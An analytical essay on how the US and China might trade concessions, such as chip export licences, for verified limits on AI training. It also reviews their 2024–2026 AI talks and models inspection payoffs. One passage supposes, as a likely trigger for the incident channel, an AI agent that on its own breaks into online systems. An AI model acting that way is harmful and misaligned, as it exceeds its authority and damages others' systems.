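# Bargaining packages for US–China verification of AI limits

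## What a verification bargain would contain and where US–China talks stand

American and Chinese companies build nearly all of the world's most capable AI systems. Officials and researchers in both countries worry that these systems could help attackers, escape their developers' control or upset the military balance, but each government has a reason to continue development as long as the other does. One proposed solution is a verification bargain, in which both governments would accept a limit on AI development and let each other check compliance, and the side that found the terms harder to accept would get something in exchange. This checking, called verification, can use inspections, instruments or intelligence.

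In a simple version of the bargain, China promises that nobody on its soil will train an AI model above a certain size, and it admits foreign monitors to its large data centers, where such training runs on specialized chips. In return, the United States licenses more chips for sale to China. Washington can offer this because its export controls forbid the sale of advanced chips and chipmaking equipment to China or require a license for it. If the monitors find a forbidden training run, the United States stops licensing the sales.

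The exchange has the four parts that any package needs: a limit, a set of checks, a concession and a response to cheating.

The limit is the promise about AI itself, in this case the cap on size. Such a promise is worth bargaining over only if an outsider has some way to tell whether the other side has broken it.

Each side uses the checks to learn whether the other is keeping the limit. In the example, they take place at declared data centers, which are sites that China has reported to the other party and opened to agreed monitoring. Washington would have to rely on satellites, spies and sales records for anything China has not reported. Monitors who can see enough to catch a violation can also see the host's trade secrets and perhaps its military ones. Intrusiveness is how much access and secret information a party gives up in this way. More intrusive checks usually catch more cheating,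 but no system catches everything. Every state therefore also has a tolerance of undetected cheating, which is the largest chance of missed violations that it would accept and still join. A government that thinks one missed violation could make it lose a war will tolerate almost no undetected cheating, and will ask for access that the other side may well refuse.

The concession is meant for a party that would otherwise reject the deal. Chip licences are a side payment, a benefit that lies outside the limit. China might want one because a cap that binds both countries equally could still freeze an American lead, and because in this version only China admits foreign monitors. Reciprocity, in which each side gives the other the same or an equivalent right, duty or concession, is another way to address the one-sided monitoring. For example, Chinese monitors could work in Texas and American ones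 in Inner Mongolia. A package can use both side payments and reciprocity.

A bargain would also include a response to cheating. In the example, this is snapback, the return of a withdrawn restriction after a party breaks the agreement. Washington had relaxed its chip controls, and now it restores them. But chips already delivered stay in China, and a bigger stock of chips makes a breakout easier, meaning a rapid move beyond the limit, openly or in secret, before the other side can respond. The concession in this example therefore adds to what the agreement limits, which a concession of aircraft would not do. Phasing reduces the exposure. The parties divide the agreement into steps and take each one only after they have carried out the one before, for instance a first round of inspections, then a first batch of chips, then more of both.

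### What governments could limit

The easiest thing to cap is the size of a training run. Developers train a model by running enormous numbers of calculations over text, images and other data, and they can count those calculations. Compute is the usual word for the processing capacity that does the work, both in training a model and in running it afterwards. The total for a training run is roughly

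number of chips × calculations per second per chip × share of that speed reached in practice × seconds of running.

Suppose a developer runs 100,000 chips, each capable of 10¹⁵ calculations a second, at 40% of that speed for 100 days. Together they would perform about 3.5 × 10²⁶ calculations. Under a cap of 10²⁶, the developer would have to stop after 29 days. Thresholds of this kind already exist in domestic law. The European Union's AI Act, for example, imposes extra duties above 10²⁵ calculations.

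The same arithmetic shows why a run of this size is hard to hide. The chips are costly, few companies can make them, and sales leave records. With cooling and other equipment, 100,000 chips might draw 140 megawatts, about what 100,000 American homes use. A load that large needs substations and power lines, and it gives off heat. Large projects also need engineers, and other people notice when engineers are hired, travel, or suddenly stop publishing. Anyone who tried to repeat the run at a small hidden site with 5,000 chips would need 2,000 days, about five and a half years.

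That protection weakens over time. If better methods halve the calculations needed for a given result every year, then after three years the hidden site needs only 250 days to train a model of the same ability, and an unrevised cap permits far more capable models than its drafters intended. Another weakness is that a power meter can show that 100,000 chips are busy, but not whether they are training a new model or answering customers' questions with an old one. To tell the two apart, monitors have to get closer to the machines, which is more intrusive.

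Governments could instead agree that no developer may release a frontier model, one at or near the highest capability reached so far, to the public until it has passed certain tests. This rule would be easy to check because outsiders can see a public release without inspecting anything. But it would cover only the models that developers release, so a company or an army could keep using a stronger model privately.

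Limits on research, such as a ban on building systems that improve themselves without human involvement, address some of the feared dangers most directly, but they are the hardest to verify. Experiments can use far fewer chips than a full training run, and researchers can carry good ideas in their heads. Inspectors would mostly have to monitor staff, including where they work, what they work on, and how much computing they use. Compute is therefore the natural choice for a first verified limit, even though it is only a proxy for what a model can do.

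### The official record

The US and Chinese governments first held official talks on AI in Geneva in May 2024. According to Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities*, the National Security Council's senior director for technology and the State Department's acting envoy for emerging technology led the American side, and the foreign ministry's department for North America and Oceania led the Chinese side. Chinese officials used the talks to protest American restrictions on China's AI sector, according to Beijing's readout. The channel did not outlast the change of administration in Washington. Asia Society blames its staffing, because generalists from the diplomatic service and the White House ran it without the institutions that can test advanced models or have authority over them.

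In Lima in November 2024, Presidents Biden and Xi affirmed that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. Well into 2026, the Asia Society still considered this the only concrete understanding on AI between the two countries. Outsiders can hardly observe whether either country is following it, and the presidents agreed on no measures to verify it.

The Chinese and American accounts of President Trump's visit to Beijing in May 2026 differ on AI. According to Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI* (2026), a Chinese foreign ministry spokesman announced that the two presidents had agreed to open a dialogue between their governments on AI. The White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026) on the same visit covers 200 Boeing aircraft, at least $17 billion a year in farm purchases, rare earths and two new boards for trade and investment. The two governments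 were evidently able to trade concessions on a large scale, but the fact sheet does not mention AI.

The two sides then discussed AI in New York on 20 September, when Vice-Premier He Lifeng and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent met about trade. *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (Zhang, 2026) gives the AI discussion one sentence. *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails* (Roytburg, 2026) reports that the American side proposed that the countries notify each other of AI incidents that bear on national security, and that looser chip controls were among Xi's main requests for the week. Xi then came to Washington on a state visit. According to China's readout, summarized in *‘Always under human control’* (Stan, 2026), he told Trump that the two sides could continue their AI dialogue and jointly prevent misuse of the technology.

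Late on 25 September the White House announced the results: a "U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue", with the next exchange due by November, and a communication channel for SI incidents. "Super intelligence" is the Trump administration's name for AI in general, not a more powerful future kind. Stan (2026), in *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel*, pointed out that the White House did not define an incident, and quoted Michael Kratsios, who directs the White House science office, warning that dialogue must not "drift toward global governance".

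Even an incident channel would take work to set up. Paul Triolo, a China technology specialist at the consultancy DGA-Albright Stonebridge, told VOA, the US-funded broadcaster, that both governments would first need domestic systems requiring major AI companies to report serious incidents to them. They would then have to agree on a threshold for notifying each other. He thought a likely trigger was an AI agent that, acting on its own, broke into websites or other online systems in one of the two countries. Such a channel could prevent a dangerous misunderstanding, and it might help the two bureaucracies learn to talk to each other about AI. It would be very weak as verification, because the side receiving a notice learns only what the sender chooses to disclose.

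Bessent described the new arrangements in a November speech to the National Committee on US-China Relations. *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026), a report from the Russian state outlet Sputnik, quotes him as saying he expected the two countries to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release. This is close to something a limit could cover, but exchanging practices obliges neither country to adopt them, and Bessent proposed no binding rule in the quoted remarks.

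The presidents met again in Shenzhen on 19 November, around the summit of the Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation forum (APEC). The title of Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026) sums up their public positions. The next day Bessent told CNBC that the two men had agreed that humans should always take part in military decisions involving AI, and that no major military operation should start without a human involved, as The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* reported. VOA noted that no written statement after the talks included this understanding. Xinhua's version, quoted in Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026), has Xi calling on the two countries to prevent security risks and keep AI under human control, but the quoted passage doesn't mention the armed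 forces. The military part therefore rests on what one American official said on television. Even if his account is accurate, the two governments have yet to say which operations count as major or how much human participation is enough. TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* adds that neither has explained how anyone would monitor compliance.

Trump announced on 20 November that he and Xi would set up "joint guardrails" on AI. KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026) found no further detail on what the guardrails would be, when the two sides would negotiate them or how they would apply. When NBC asked Trump what he meant by guardrails on a "minimal" basis, he said the two presidents had not gone into definitions, according to HuffPost Greece's *Τραμπ*.

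It is unclear whether the November round of the dialogue took place. VOA had reported that it was likely to happen around or during the APEC summit. The presidents did discuss AI there, and one or both governments may regard that as having met the deadline. As of early December 2026, there is no confirmed record of a separate session, its participants or its results. The incident channel was also unfinished on the day of the Shenzhen meeting, when Veja's *O pedido de Xi Jinping aos EUA* reported that its details were still to be settled in the following days.

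Neither the US nor China is known to have published a signed AI safety pact. The White House describes the September outcome as consisting of the dialogue and the channel, although Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, called it a "pact".

None of these steps limits training, release or research, or gives either country the right to inspect anything in the other. Chip controls were handled separately. Xi asked for looser controls in September, the Commerce Department tightened them on 16 November, three days before Shenzhen, and no public statement ties either move to a promise about AI development. The clearest public call for verification in these months came from Dario Amodei, the head of the AI developer Anthropic. In September he urged the UN Security Council to begin with small agreements that every country could accept, such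 as a ban on using AI to make biological weapons, then to build systems through which governments could verify each other's commitments, and then to add a global alert system. Roytburg noted that this went much further than the American proposal. Washington and Beijing have in effect started with the last of these steps, an alert system, but only between their two countries.

People who follow the talks disagree about how soon the two countries might get to the rest. Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official now at the Council on Foreign Relations, suggested in remarks reported by VOA that the September results may already be close to the most the two countries can agree on, because China is close enough behind the United States to believe it can catch up. Asia Society puts more weight on a practical obstacle, which is that in both capitals the people who know how to test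 advanced models lack the authority to bind anyone, while those with authority lack the testing skills. Even willing leaders would therefore have trouble staffing an inspection regime. Asia Society forecasts a process of at least one to two years that yields technical channels, political oversight and narrow confidence-building measures, starting with risks both sides already recognize, such as cyberattacks and the misuse of biology.

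## Working out what each side could accept

Before designers can judge the value of a concession, they need to estimate how much undetected cheating each country would tolerate from the other and how much inspection it would tolerate at home. Neither government is known to have stated either threshold for AI, so designers have to infer both from official statements, conduct under older arms control treaties, unofficial talks between experts, and what each government stands to lose. All of this evidence is weak, and some of it conflicts.

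An estimate of how often cheating would go undetected means little unless it specifies the violation and how long it takes. The hidden site with 5,000 chips from the previous section would need about five and a half years to repeat a large training run. If monitors have a 30% chance of finding it in any one year, they would miss it for a whole year 70% of the time, but they would miss it until the run ended only about 14% of the time (0.7 to the power 5.5). If better methods later shorten the run to 250 days, the same monitors would miss it until the end about 78% of the time. So an official who rejects a 70% yearly miss rate might still accept the regime in its early years, and one who accepts it at the start might want to leave three years later.

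The stakes roughly determine how high a chance of missing a secret run a government can accept. If it believes that one completed secret run would do it ten times as much harm as the agreement does good, and it assumes the other side will certainly try, it should accept no more than a one in ten chance of missing the run. If it thinks there is only an even chance that the other side will try, the limit rises to one in five. Outsiders cannot observe how a government weighs the harm against the benefit or how likely it thinks an attempt is, and officials may never have put numbers on either.

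Tolerance of inspection is harder to quantify because it depends on the method and the site. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, treat security cameras as much less invasive than letting a verifier re-run part of a developer's work. A government might allow cameras but not re-running in a commercial data center, and refuse both at a military site. Designers could mark each method at each site as acceptable, acceptable in return for concessions, or unacceptable. Scher and Thiergart judge that most of the technical methods need years of research, and that until they are ready, physical access often has to take their place. A government that refuses to admit inspectors today is therefore rejecting most of the verification now available.

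Official statements are a poor guide to what each side could accept. *Verification*, a 1985 book by Allan Krass for the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute, discusses the plan for eliminating nuclear weapons that Bernard Baruch presented for the United States in June 1946. The first important Soviet-American argument over disarmament was more about how controls would relate to the elimination of the weapons than about the amount of inspection. Krass concluded that arguments about verification often reflect deeper disagreements about military doctrine and about whether arms control is a good idea at all. So when an official calls an AI agreement unverifiable, better instruments may or may not change the official's position. Even an official who wants a deal has a reason to ask for more access than necessary, because doing so leaves room for concessions.

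### The American standards

American officials have at least argued about verification in public for decades, and they left behind two standards, "adequate" and "effective".

Adequacy came first, in the 1960s and 1970s. Krass ties it to the doctrine that when arsenals are already large, small changes in the military balance make no military difference, and so no political one. If each side has thousands of warheads, a few dozen hidden ones do not change what either can do, and verification that misses them can still be adequate. According to the Congressional Research Service (1982), officials graded adequacy on a five-level scale of confidence, from high to very low. The service cites Defense Secretary Harold Brown's 1979 testimony on SALT II, the second treaty from the Strategic Arms Limitation Talks. It also distinguishes monitoring, which is the collection of data, from verification,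 in which officials assess the data, decide how much a finding matters and choose a response. Two governments could therefore share every camera feed and still disagree about whether either had committed a violation that mattered.

The Reagan administration replaced the standard of "adequate" verification with the stricter "effective" verification. The conservative Heritage Foundation's *The Verification Issue* explains the change as an emphasis on on-site inspection. The SALT treaties had counted missile launchers, which satellites could in theory detect, but not warheads, which nobody could count without inspections that Moscow refused. The inspections the Soviets would tolerate had in effect decided what the treaties limited. Krass thought the new word reflected a change of doctrine, because its proponents believed that even marginal superiority, or the appearance of it, was worth having.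 He thought almost 40 years of evidence supported only one workable test, which is whether a state can detect militarily significant violations in time to respond appropriately.

For AI, the choice between effective and adequate verification depends on whether a small lead matters. McGuire says in *How Trump Should Approach AI Talks With China* that China is eight months behind the United States and that models double in capability every four months, which would make the American lead worth two doublings. Someone who expects a lead of that size to decide a cyber conflict will want effective verification, while someone who thinks Chinese developers will soon have similar tools anyway can accept adequate verification.

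A hidden program also poses a particular risk to the leading country, which could be overtaken. Suppose both countries stop training new frontier models while the United States is eight months ahead, and China secretly continues at a quarter of the normal pace. China would catch up after 32 months and then take the lead if American developers were still paused. If the United States cheated at the same pace instead, its lead would grow to sixteen months over the same period, which would be bad for China but would leave it behind, as it was when it signed. If American developers would need six months to restart, detecting the Chinese program in time means finding it within 26 months.

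American law gives skeptics in Congress a way to challenge whether a deal can be verified. Under a statute published on govinfo, the chairman or senior minority member of the relevant House or Senate committee can require the secretary of state to report how far an arms control proposal can be verified. It is unclear whether a cap on AI training would count as arms control, and a president might avoid a Senate vote by not calling the deal a treaty. Effective verification has also never been an absolute requirement. An article in The Foreign Service Journal (2009) advised administrations to admit when it is out of reach, and added that the United States can still pursue the agreement if it judges that to be in its interest.

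The Trump administration has not publicly applied either standard to AI. In May 2026 Bessent described the planned talks as a way to keep advanced models from non-state actors, according to Fudan University's *Xi-Trump Meeting Recalibrates China–U.S. AI Competition and Cooperation* (2026). If that is the purpose, a secret Chinese government project would not defeat it, and Washington could tolerate failing to detect one. But Bessent also called it of utmost importance that the United States keep its lead, and a cap on training would put that lead at risk. How much undetected activity Washington could tolerate probably depends on which limit is being negotiated.

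The evidence is better on what Americans will let foreigners see. Under the 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles, Soviet inspectors watched the gates of a rocket-motor plant in Magna, Utah. The United States has also joined the Chemical Weapons Convention, but the law Congress passed to carry it out lets the president refuse an inspection that may threaten national security. Inspectors at an AI company's data center would see the property of a private firm that may also serve the Pentagon, so both precedents apply, the first for admitting inspectors and the second for refusing them.

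### China's record and what Chinese experts say

McGuire gives the usual American case that Beijing will not accept limits. He writes that China has long refused substantive arms control with the United States and has a poor record of keeping the commitments it does make. He reports that leading strategists in the People's Liberation Army have called arms control a "struggle" that great powers use to protect their advantages, and have blamed Soviet concessions for weakening the Soviet Union. He also attributes China's resistance to its leaders never having been through anything like the Cuban missile crisis. Washington and Moscow agreed on nothing of substance until that crisis, then signed a hotline agreement and a partial test ban within nine months.

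McGuire led American policy on AI and China under President Biden and wants tighter chip controls, so his account needs corroboration. He cites no broken commitment to support the claim about compliance. But the suspicion he attributes to the strategists is plausible, because a training cap could commit China to staying behind the United States.

Chinese writers make a similar complaint about chips. A Fudan University analysis describes the debate in Washington as being about how to preserve American dominance and prevent China from catching up. It predicts that China will refuse "conditional approval" in place of fair market access. The immediate objection is to US rules from January 2026, which require chips bound for China to pass through the United States for testing and give the US government a share of the revenue. The analysis warns that accepting such terms could amount to recognizing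 Washington's authority over supply chain rules.

Those rules also raise the secrecy problem. Fudan University reports that the testing requirement increased Chinese concern about tampering and backdoors, which are hidden ways for an outsider to get into a machine. The concern covers what Americans might put into the equipment as well as what they might learn from it. An American-made monitoring device in a Chinese data center would presumably attract the same suspicion. China objects partly because the testing is unilateral, so its objection doesn't show how it would respond to equipment that both sides had built or examined. The same analysis also describes a Chinese willingness to discuss AI safety and stable supply chains.

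The best evidence against McGuire's account is that China accepted a legal duty to admit foreign inspectors to its industry when it ratified the Chemical Weapons Convention in 1997. Members must declare relevant chemical facilities, including civilian plants, and let inspectors into them. A member can also request a short-notice challenge inspection of any site in another member state.

How far that precedent applies to AI is debatable. The chemical weapons inspectors work for an international organization in The Hague, the United States has the same duties as China, and the treaty abolishes a class of weapons for everyone, so it does not preserve anyone's lead. No member requested a challenge inspection in the treaty's first 25 years, so nobody knows how China would have behaved at a site it had not declared. The precedent supports the fairly narrow conclusion that China can accept intrusive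 routine inspections when the rules are equal and the inspectors do not answer to the United States. It does not support a proposal for American inspectors to visit only Chinese sites.

Experts from the two countries have also been meeting in unofficial talks, known as Track II. Tsinghua University's Center for International Security and Strategy and the Brookings Institution have held 14 rounds on AI and security since October 2019, according to *Development, Application, and Governance of Artificial Intelligence in China and the U.S.* (Xiao, Sun and colleagues, 2026). In this collection, Xiao Qian, the center's deputy director, writes that, in her experience, many experts on both sides have similar concerns about where AI is going. The talks she describes cover loss of control over AI systems, AI-enabled cyberattacks and biological risks. She fears that one government could mistake a malfunction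 in the other's system for a deliberate attack.

Her colleagues are more guarded, which makes them more useful to a designer. Sun Chenghao writes that nuclear weapons and other strategic capabilities are too sensitive for much mutual transparency in the near term, and that problems of verification and trust make talks even harder. He would start with civilian matters such as risk assessment, where he sees considerable room. Qi Haotian, in the same collection, says that neither country is willing or likely to give up military advantage in AI on its own initiative. Together, the essays suggest that China would tolerate some shared work on civilian systems but almost no access to military ones. American officials might well draw the line in the same place.

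None of this is evidence that Beijing would accept inspections of data centers. Xiao proposes more expert dialogue, better channels for reporting incidents, joint discussion of testing, and confidence-building measures on military AI and cyber stability. Scholars who attend 14 rounds of talks with Americans are also likely to be friendlier to cooperation than the officials who would have to approve an inspection. The talks could still produce better evidence. *Challenges and Opportunities for US-China Collaboration on Artificial Intelligence Governance* (Camp and Bachman 2025), a paper from the American nuclear weapons laboratory Sandia, recommends bringing more scientists and technical experts into the talks. People who run data centers could go through the list of methods and sites with their counterparts and learn whether each refusal is meant to protect secrets or is a matter of principle.

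### Equal checks, unequal assurance

Equally strict inspections would protect the United States much more than China. Suppose neither country could hide more than 1.5% of its own chips. *The Myth of the AI Race* (2026), an article in *Foreign Affairs*, puts American firms' share of the world's AI compute at roughly 70% and Chinese firms' share at about 10%. On those figures, the United States could hide up to 1.05% of the world's compute (1.5% of 70%), equal to 10.5% of China's total, while China could hide up to 0.15%, equal to about 0.2% of the American total.

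The gap between the two results grows with the square of the gap in compute. America has seven times as much compute as China, so if both hide the same share of their chips, America's hidden stock is 49 times as large relative to China's total as China's hidden stock is relative to America's. To give China the assurance that America gets, inspectors would have to keep hidden chips in the United States down to 0.03% of the American total. Lowering America's assurance to China's level instead would mean letting China hide almost three quarters of its chips.

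Newer figures give much the same picture, although the result depends on what is counted. In October 2026 the research group Epoch AI used customs and production data to estimate where the chips have gone since 2022 (*Geopolitics of AI*). Its earlier *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026) estimates who owned them at the end of 2025. The American figure in that earlier estimate covers only five large companies, and the Chinese figure excludes smuggled chips and computing that Chinese firms rent abroad.

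| Source | What it counts | US share | Chinese share | Hidden US chips, as a share of China's total | Hidden Chinese chips, as a share of the US total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *The Myth of the AI Race* | Control by firms | about 70% | about 10% | 10.5% | 0.21% |
| Epoch AI, October 2026 | Where chips ended up | 72% | about 10% | 10.8% | 0.21% |
| Epoch AI, April 2026 | Ownership | over 70% | just over 5% | about 21% | about 0.11% |

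Smuggled chips and rented computing could make China's real share larger than these figures. If it were 20% and America's were still 70%, the hidden American chips would equal about 5% of the Chinese total, and the hidden Chinese chips about 0.4% of the American total. The American side could therefore still hide far more relative to its rival's total.

All of this assumes that each side can establish how many chips the other has, which neither can do at the moment. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that smugglers had brought between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100-equivalents (computing power expressed as a number of Nvidia H100 chips) into China by the end of 2025. Epoch AI also puts Google's holding at around 5 million, roughly a quarter of the world's total, which implies about 20 million worldwide. In the worked example China would then be hiding about 30,000, so the uncertainty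 about smuggling alone is more than 40 times the violation that inspectors are supposed to rule out. Staff at the Federal Reserve (2026) treat the known Chinese data centers as a lower bound because coverage is limited and the data are opaque. A newsletter article, ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?*, acknowledges high variability in its own estimate and urges Washington to make cloud providers identify their customers. American companies disclose much more, but Beijing would still be uncertain. Epoch AI can place the capacity of Google's own chips only between 3.1 and 4.5 million H100-equivalents, a range almost seven times as wide as the 210,000 that the United States would be hiding in the example.

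A government can dislike inspectors and also be badly frightened of being cheated. People who discuss these bargains often overlook this about China when they assume that America wants near-certain detection and China would accept loose checks as long as its own sites stayed closed. If Beijing cares about the balance of computing power, it has reason to demand much finer checks in the United States than Washington needs in China.

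China might accept verification that misses some violations. It is already behind, so a secret American program would widen the gap but wouldn't take away a Chinese lead. It can also learn a lot from American journalists, court cases and disgruntled employees, while Washington has fewer such sources in China. And Beijing may want an agreement mainly for the chips that come with it, in which case it could tolerate a few missed violations.

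Washington's strictness makes more sense given the absolute number of hidden chips than given their ratio to its own stock, which is tiny. At the chip speeds used in the previous section, 30,000 hidden Chinese chips could reach a cap of 10²⁶ calculations in a little over three months, and 210,000 hidden American chips could reach it in two weeks. If the danger is a single forbidden model, either stock is enough to train one, so each side has grounds to be strict. In the 32-month race, the pace of the hidden program matters, and a program with 0.2% of America's compute might be far too slow to close the gap. To predict how strict Washington would be, a designer has to find out which of these dangers it fears.

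How strict China would be could change quickly. Scher and Thiergart describe a scenario, which they call plausible but not a forecast, in which an American company working with the US government builds a system that can do almost all remote work. The United States has about 80% of the world's AI chips. Chinese leaders fear that the Americans will use the system to improve AI far beyond human ability, and they threaten war if development continues. To avoid war, the two governments agree to let China verify that American development is moving slowly. Because China has so little compute, most of the monitoring is of the United States. China might also receive the previous generation of models or a share of American growth.

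Nothing like this happened in early 2026, when the story was set, and a threat of war is an extreme way to obtain inspections. But even McGuire, who considers an effective agreement with China unattainable today, sees a similar incentive. If Beijing believed the American lead was wide and growing fast, McGuire argues, it would come to see even modest limits on American AI as in its interest. China would then be the side asking for strict checks, and American companies would have to decide how much inspectors could see.

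## Calculating whether a concession can close the gap

To confirm that a training run stayed under an agreed cap, inspectors would need to know how many chips a data center holds, how they are connected and how heavily they have been used. Daley (2026) points out in *Proving the Negative* that the same records could show how quickly the host country can mobilize its computing power, where its bottlenecks are and which sites do national security work. Stricter inspection therefore reveals more secrets, so the inspected country will want something in return.

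Coe and Vaynman (2019), in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, regard the conflict between transparency and security as the main obstacle to arms control. In their model, one state can arm in secret while another monitors it. Inspection has to be thorough enough that the first state does not expect to gain from arming in secret. It also has to reveal so little that the second state would rather keep the deal than use what it has learned to attack or to arm itself. If the least inspection that would deter secret arming reveals too much to meet the second condition, the two states cannot make a deal.

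The model already allows for concessions. The watching state can reward compliance with better terms on whatever the two are disputing, and withdraw the reward if it detects cheating. Some deals still fail because no division of the gains would leave both states better off than they would be without a deal. A side payment can't save these deals, because it changes only the division. If inspection revealed only whether a state was complying, the two states could always make a deal without perfect detection, however tempting cheating was.

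Iraq in the 1990s is the clearest failure Coe and Vaynman describe. Iraq had suspended its weapons programs by 1996, but Saddam Hussein still obstructed inspections of his palaces and of the Special Security Office. That office was responsible for both hiding the weapons programs and protecting Saddam, whom the United States was trying to overthrow. The CIA had reportedly used inspection visits to coordinate with plotters. Senior American officials took the obstruction as evidence that Iraq was still hiding weapons. American officials could misread a Chinese refusal to open a data center in the same way.

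The negotiators of the 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles eased the conflict. The United States first proposed inspections anywhere at any time, then concluded that it could not accept them itself. It settled for close monitoring of a single production plant, where a sensor would show whether a missile leaving the gate was a banned type without revealing the design of the permitted ones. American officials understood that the Soviet Union could still hide some violations.

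These cases are good evidence that the conflict can prevent a deal, but weaker evidence that it is usually the main reason deals fail, since Coe and Vaynman chose the settings they studied. It is also uncertain how severe the conflict would be for AI. Large data centers are easy to see, like missile silos, but Daley notes that one cluster of chips may serve customers, researchers and spies.

In *Verification for International AI Governance*, Harack, Trager and colleagues (2025) call the conflict the central political challenge for some AI agreements, assuming that armies and intelligence agencies will use AI for secret work and that treaties may have to cover that work. They propose a solution similar to the missile sensor. Both countries would install single-purpose monitoring hardware in data centers, and a separate data center that both had checked would analyze the secret records without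 exposing them. They judge that governments cannot verify rules on data center computing today but probably could after five years of serious effort. Daley is less confident, and says we can only conjecture whether monitors could separate evidence of compliance from secrets when the other party is a hostile state.

### A test for a payment

A designer can combine the risk of missed cheating and the cost of inspection in one formula. A side's net gain from joining the agreement is

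B − (1 − p)qL − c + T

where

- B is the benefit of the limit,
- p is the chance that the checks detect cheating in time,
- q is the chance that the other side cheats,
- L is the loss from cheating that the checks miss,
- c is the cost of being inspected, including the secrets it exposes,
- T is the net value of concessions, positive for the side that receives them and negative for the side that pays.

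The middle term is the expected loss from undetected cheating, which a side suffers only if the other side cheats and the checks miss it. Staying out counts as zero, so a side should join if its result is positive.

The numbers in this example are invented. Each side thinks the other has a 30% chance of cheating. For the United States, B is 10 and L is 100. For China, B is 6 and L is only 20, on the assumption that a secret American program would widen an existing gap. The harm from being inspected rises faster for China because, as Coe and Vaynman argue, inspectors learn more new information in a closed society than in an open one.

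| Inspection | p | US cost of inspection | US net gain | Chinese cost of inspection | Chinese net gain | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 0.5 | 1 | −6 | 1 | +2 | −4 |
| Medium | 0.8 | 2 | +2 | 6 | −1.2 | +0.8 |
| High | 0.95 | 5 | +3.5 | 10 | −4.3 | −0.8 |

At medium inspection, the United States expects to lose 6 from missed cheating (0.2 × 0.3 × 100) and 2 from being inspected, which leaves it 2 of its original 10. China expects to lose 1.2 from missed cheating and 6 from being inspected, so it is 1.2 short.

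The two sides can agree only on medium inspection, and only if the United States makes a concession to China. The United States can give up at most 2 and China needs at least 1.2, so any concession worth between those amounts closes the gap. A concession worth 1.6 would leave each side 0.4 ahead. Low inspection fails because the United States would need 6 from China, which gains only 2. High inspection fails because China needs 4.3 and the United States can give up only 3.5.

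Better instruments could close the gap without a payment. If a device like the missile sensor cut China's cost of medium inspection from 6 to 4.5, China would have a net gain of 0.3 and need no concession.

Daley warns that better monitoring can also make agreement harder. Analysts could use AI to infer more from innocent-looking records, including those stored years earlier, so the inspected country would want to hand over less. In the invented case, raising p from 0.8 to 0.9 would reduce the two sides' combined expected losses by 3.6. Better analysis would therefore leave them worse off overall only if it increased their combined harm from being inspected by more than that.

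### When the payment makes cheating worse

So far the payment has worked like cash, costing the United States exactly what it is worth to China. If the payment is chips instead, American companies would sell them at a profit, so the sale itself might cost the United States nothing. But China could use the chips in a secret training run, which would raise America's L.

Suppose China values a batch of chips at 1.2 or slightly more, which is enough for it to accept a deal with medium inspection. If the chips raise America's L from 100 to 120, America's gain falls from 2 to 0.8 and the deal still works. If they raise it to 140, the gain is −0.4 and the deal fails. The break-even point is an L of about 133. Harack and colleagues reach a similar conclusion without doing this calculation. They think that governments could already verify an agreement to share chips, but that the sender would have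 to find the risk of misuse tolerable.

Chips could also lower p by giving inspectors less time. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) models a leading country that pauses AI development while a follower, six months behind, secretly continues. On Gan's assumed figures, the follower catches up in 12 months. If the follower's own research is about twice as fast and it borrows less from the leader, it needs 9.1 months. With as much compute as the leader, it needs 4.4 months.

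To apply Gan's times to the invented case, suppose that the 80% chance of detection at medium inspection is for a 12-month violation, and that inspectors have the same chance each month of finding a violation they haven't yet found. They would then have a 70% chance of finding a 9.1-month violation before it succeeded, and a 45% chance of finding a 4.4-month one. Even if L stayed at 100, the American gain would be −0.9 in the first case and −8.6 in the second. Only an enormous sale would give China as much compute as the United States, but the deal would fail with a much smaller one.

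Stricter inspection can partly make up for the danger. Each additional point of L reduces the United States' payoff by only a quarter as much at high inspection as at medium, because the checks miss 5% of cheating instead of 20%. Suppose again that every 1.2 worth of chips raises L by 40. To accept high inspection, China would need chips worth 4.3, which would raise L to about 243. The United States would still be 1.35 ahead, even though the table shows a negative total for high inspection. The total is reliable only when the giver of a payment loses as much as the receiver gains. But so many chips would probably speed up a breakout too. If they cut the catch-up time to 9.1 months, the United States would end up 2.5 behind.

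A designer therefore needs to estimate how much the receiver values any concession and how it affects L and p. [Actual chip proposals](#) differ widely in how much control the seller keeps.

### What the calculation leaves out

Every number in the case is a guess, and the result is fragile. At medium inspection the total turns negative if q is 0.34 instead of 0.3, if China's benefit from the limit is 5 instead of 6, or if Beijing fears a secret American program enough to put its own L at 40. No government could estimate these quantities that precisely. The formula is more useful for finding which disagreement matters most than for predicting whether a deal will hold.

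Some critics doubt that B is positive for both sides. Trachtenberg (2025), in *Why Arms Control Must Fail*, argues that meaningful arms control is impossible because China and Russia want to upset the stability that the United States wants to preserve. If he is right about AI, China's B is close to zero, and China would need a payment of more than 7 to accept medium inspection. *The Manhattan Trap* (2025) accepts that the conflict between transparency and security would probably defeat arms control for AI in general, but argues that an agreement to control the development of superintelligence could succeed without an ideal balance between the two. One reason might be a very large B. If we added 7 to each side's benefit in the invented case, both would accept all three levels of inspection without a payment.

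The invented case also keeps q at 0.3 however strict the inspection is, although a state that expects to be caught has less reason to cheat. In Gan's main example, a country gets 2.5 from complying, 3.2 from cheating successfully and 1.0 from being caught, so a 32% chance of detection makes cheating no better than complying. If high inspection cut q to 0.05 in the invented case, the United States would gain 4.75 and China would be 4.05 short, so a cash payment could close the gap there too. But deterrence works only on a government that weighs its options this way, and one that cheated anyway would still succeed 68% of the time at a 32% chance of detection.

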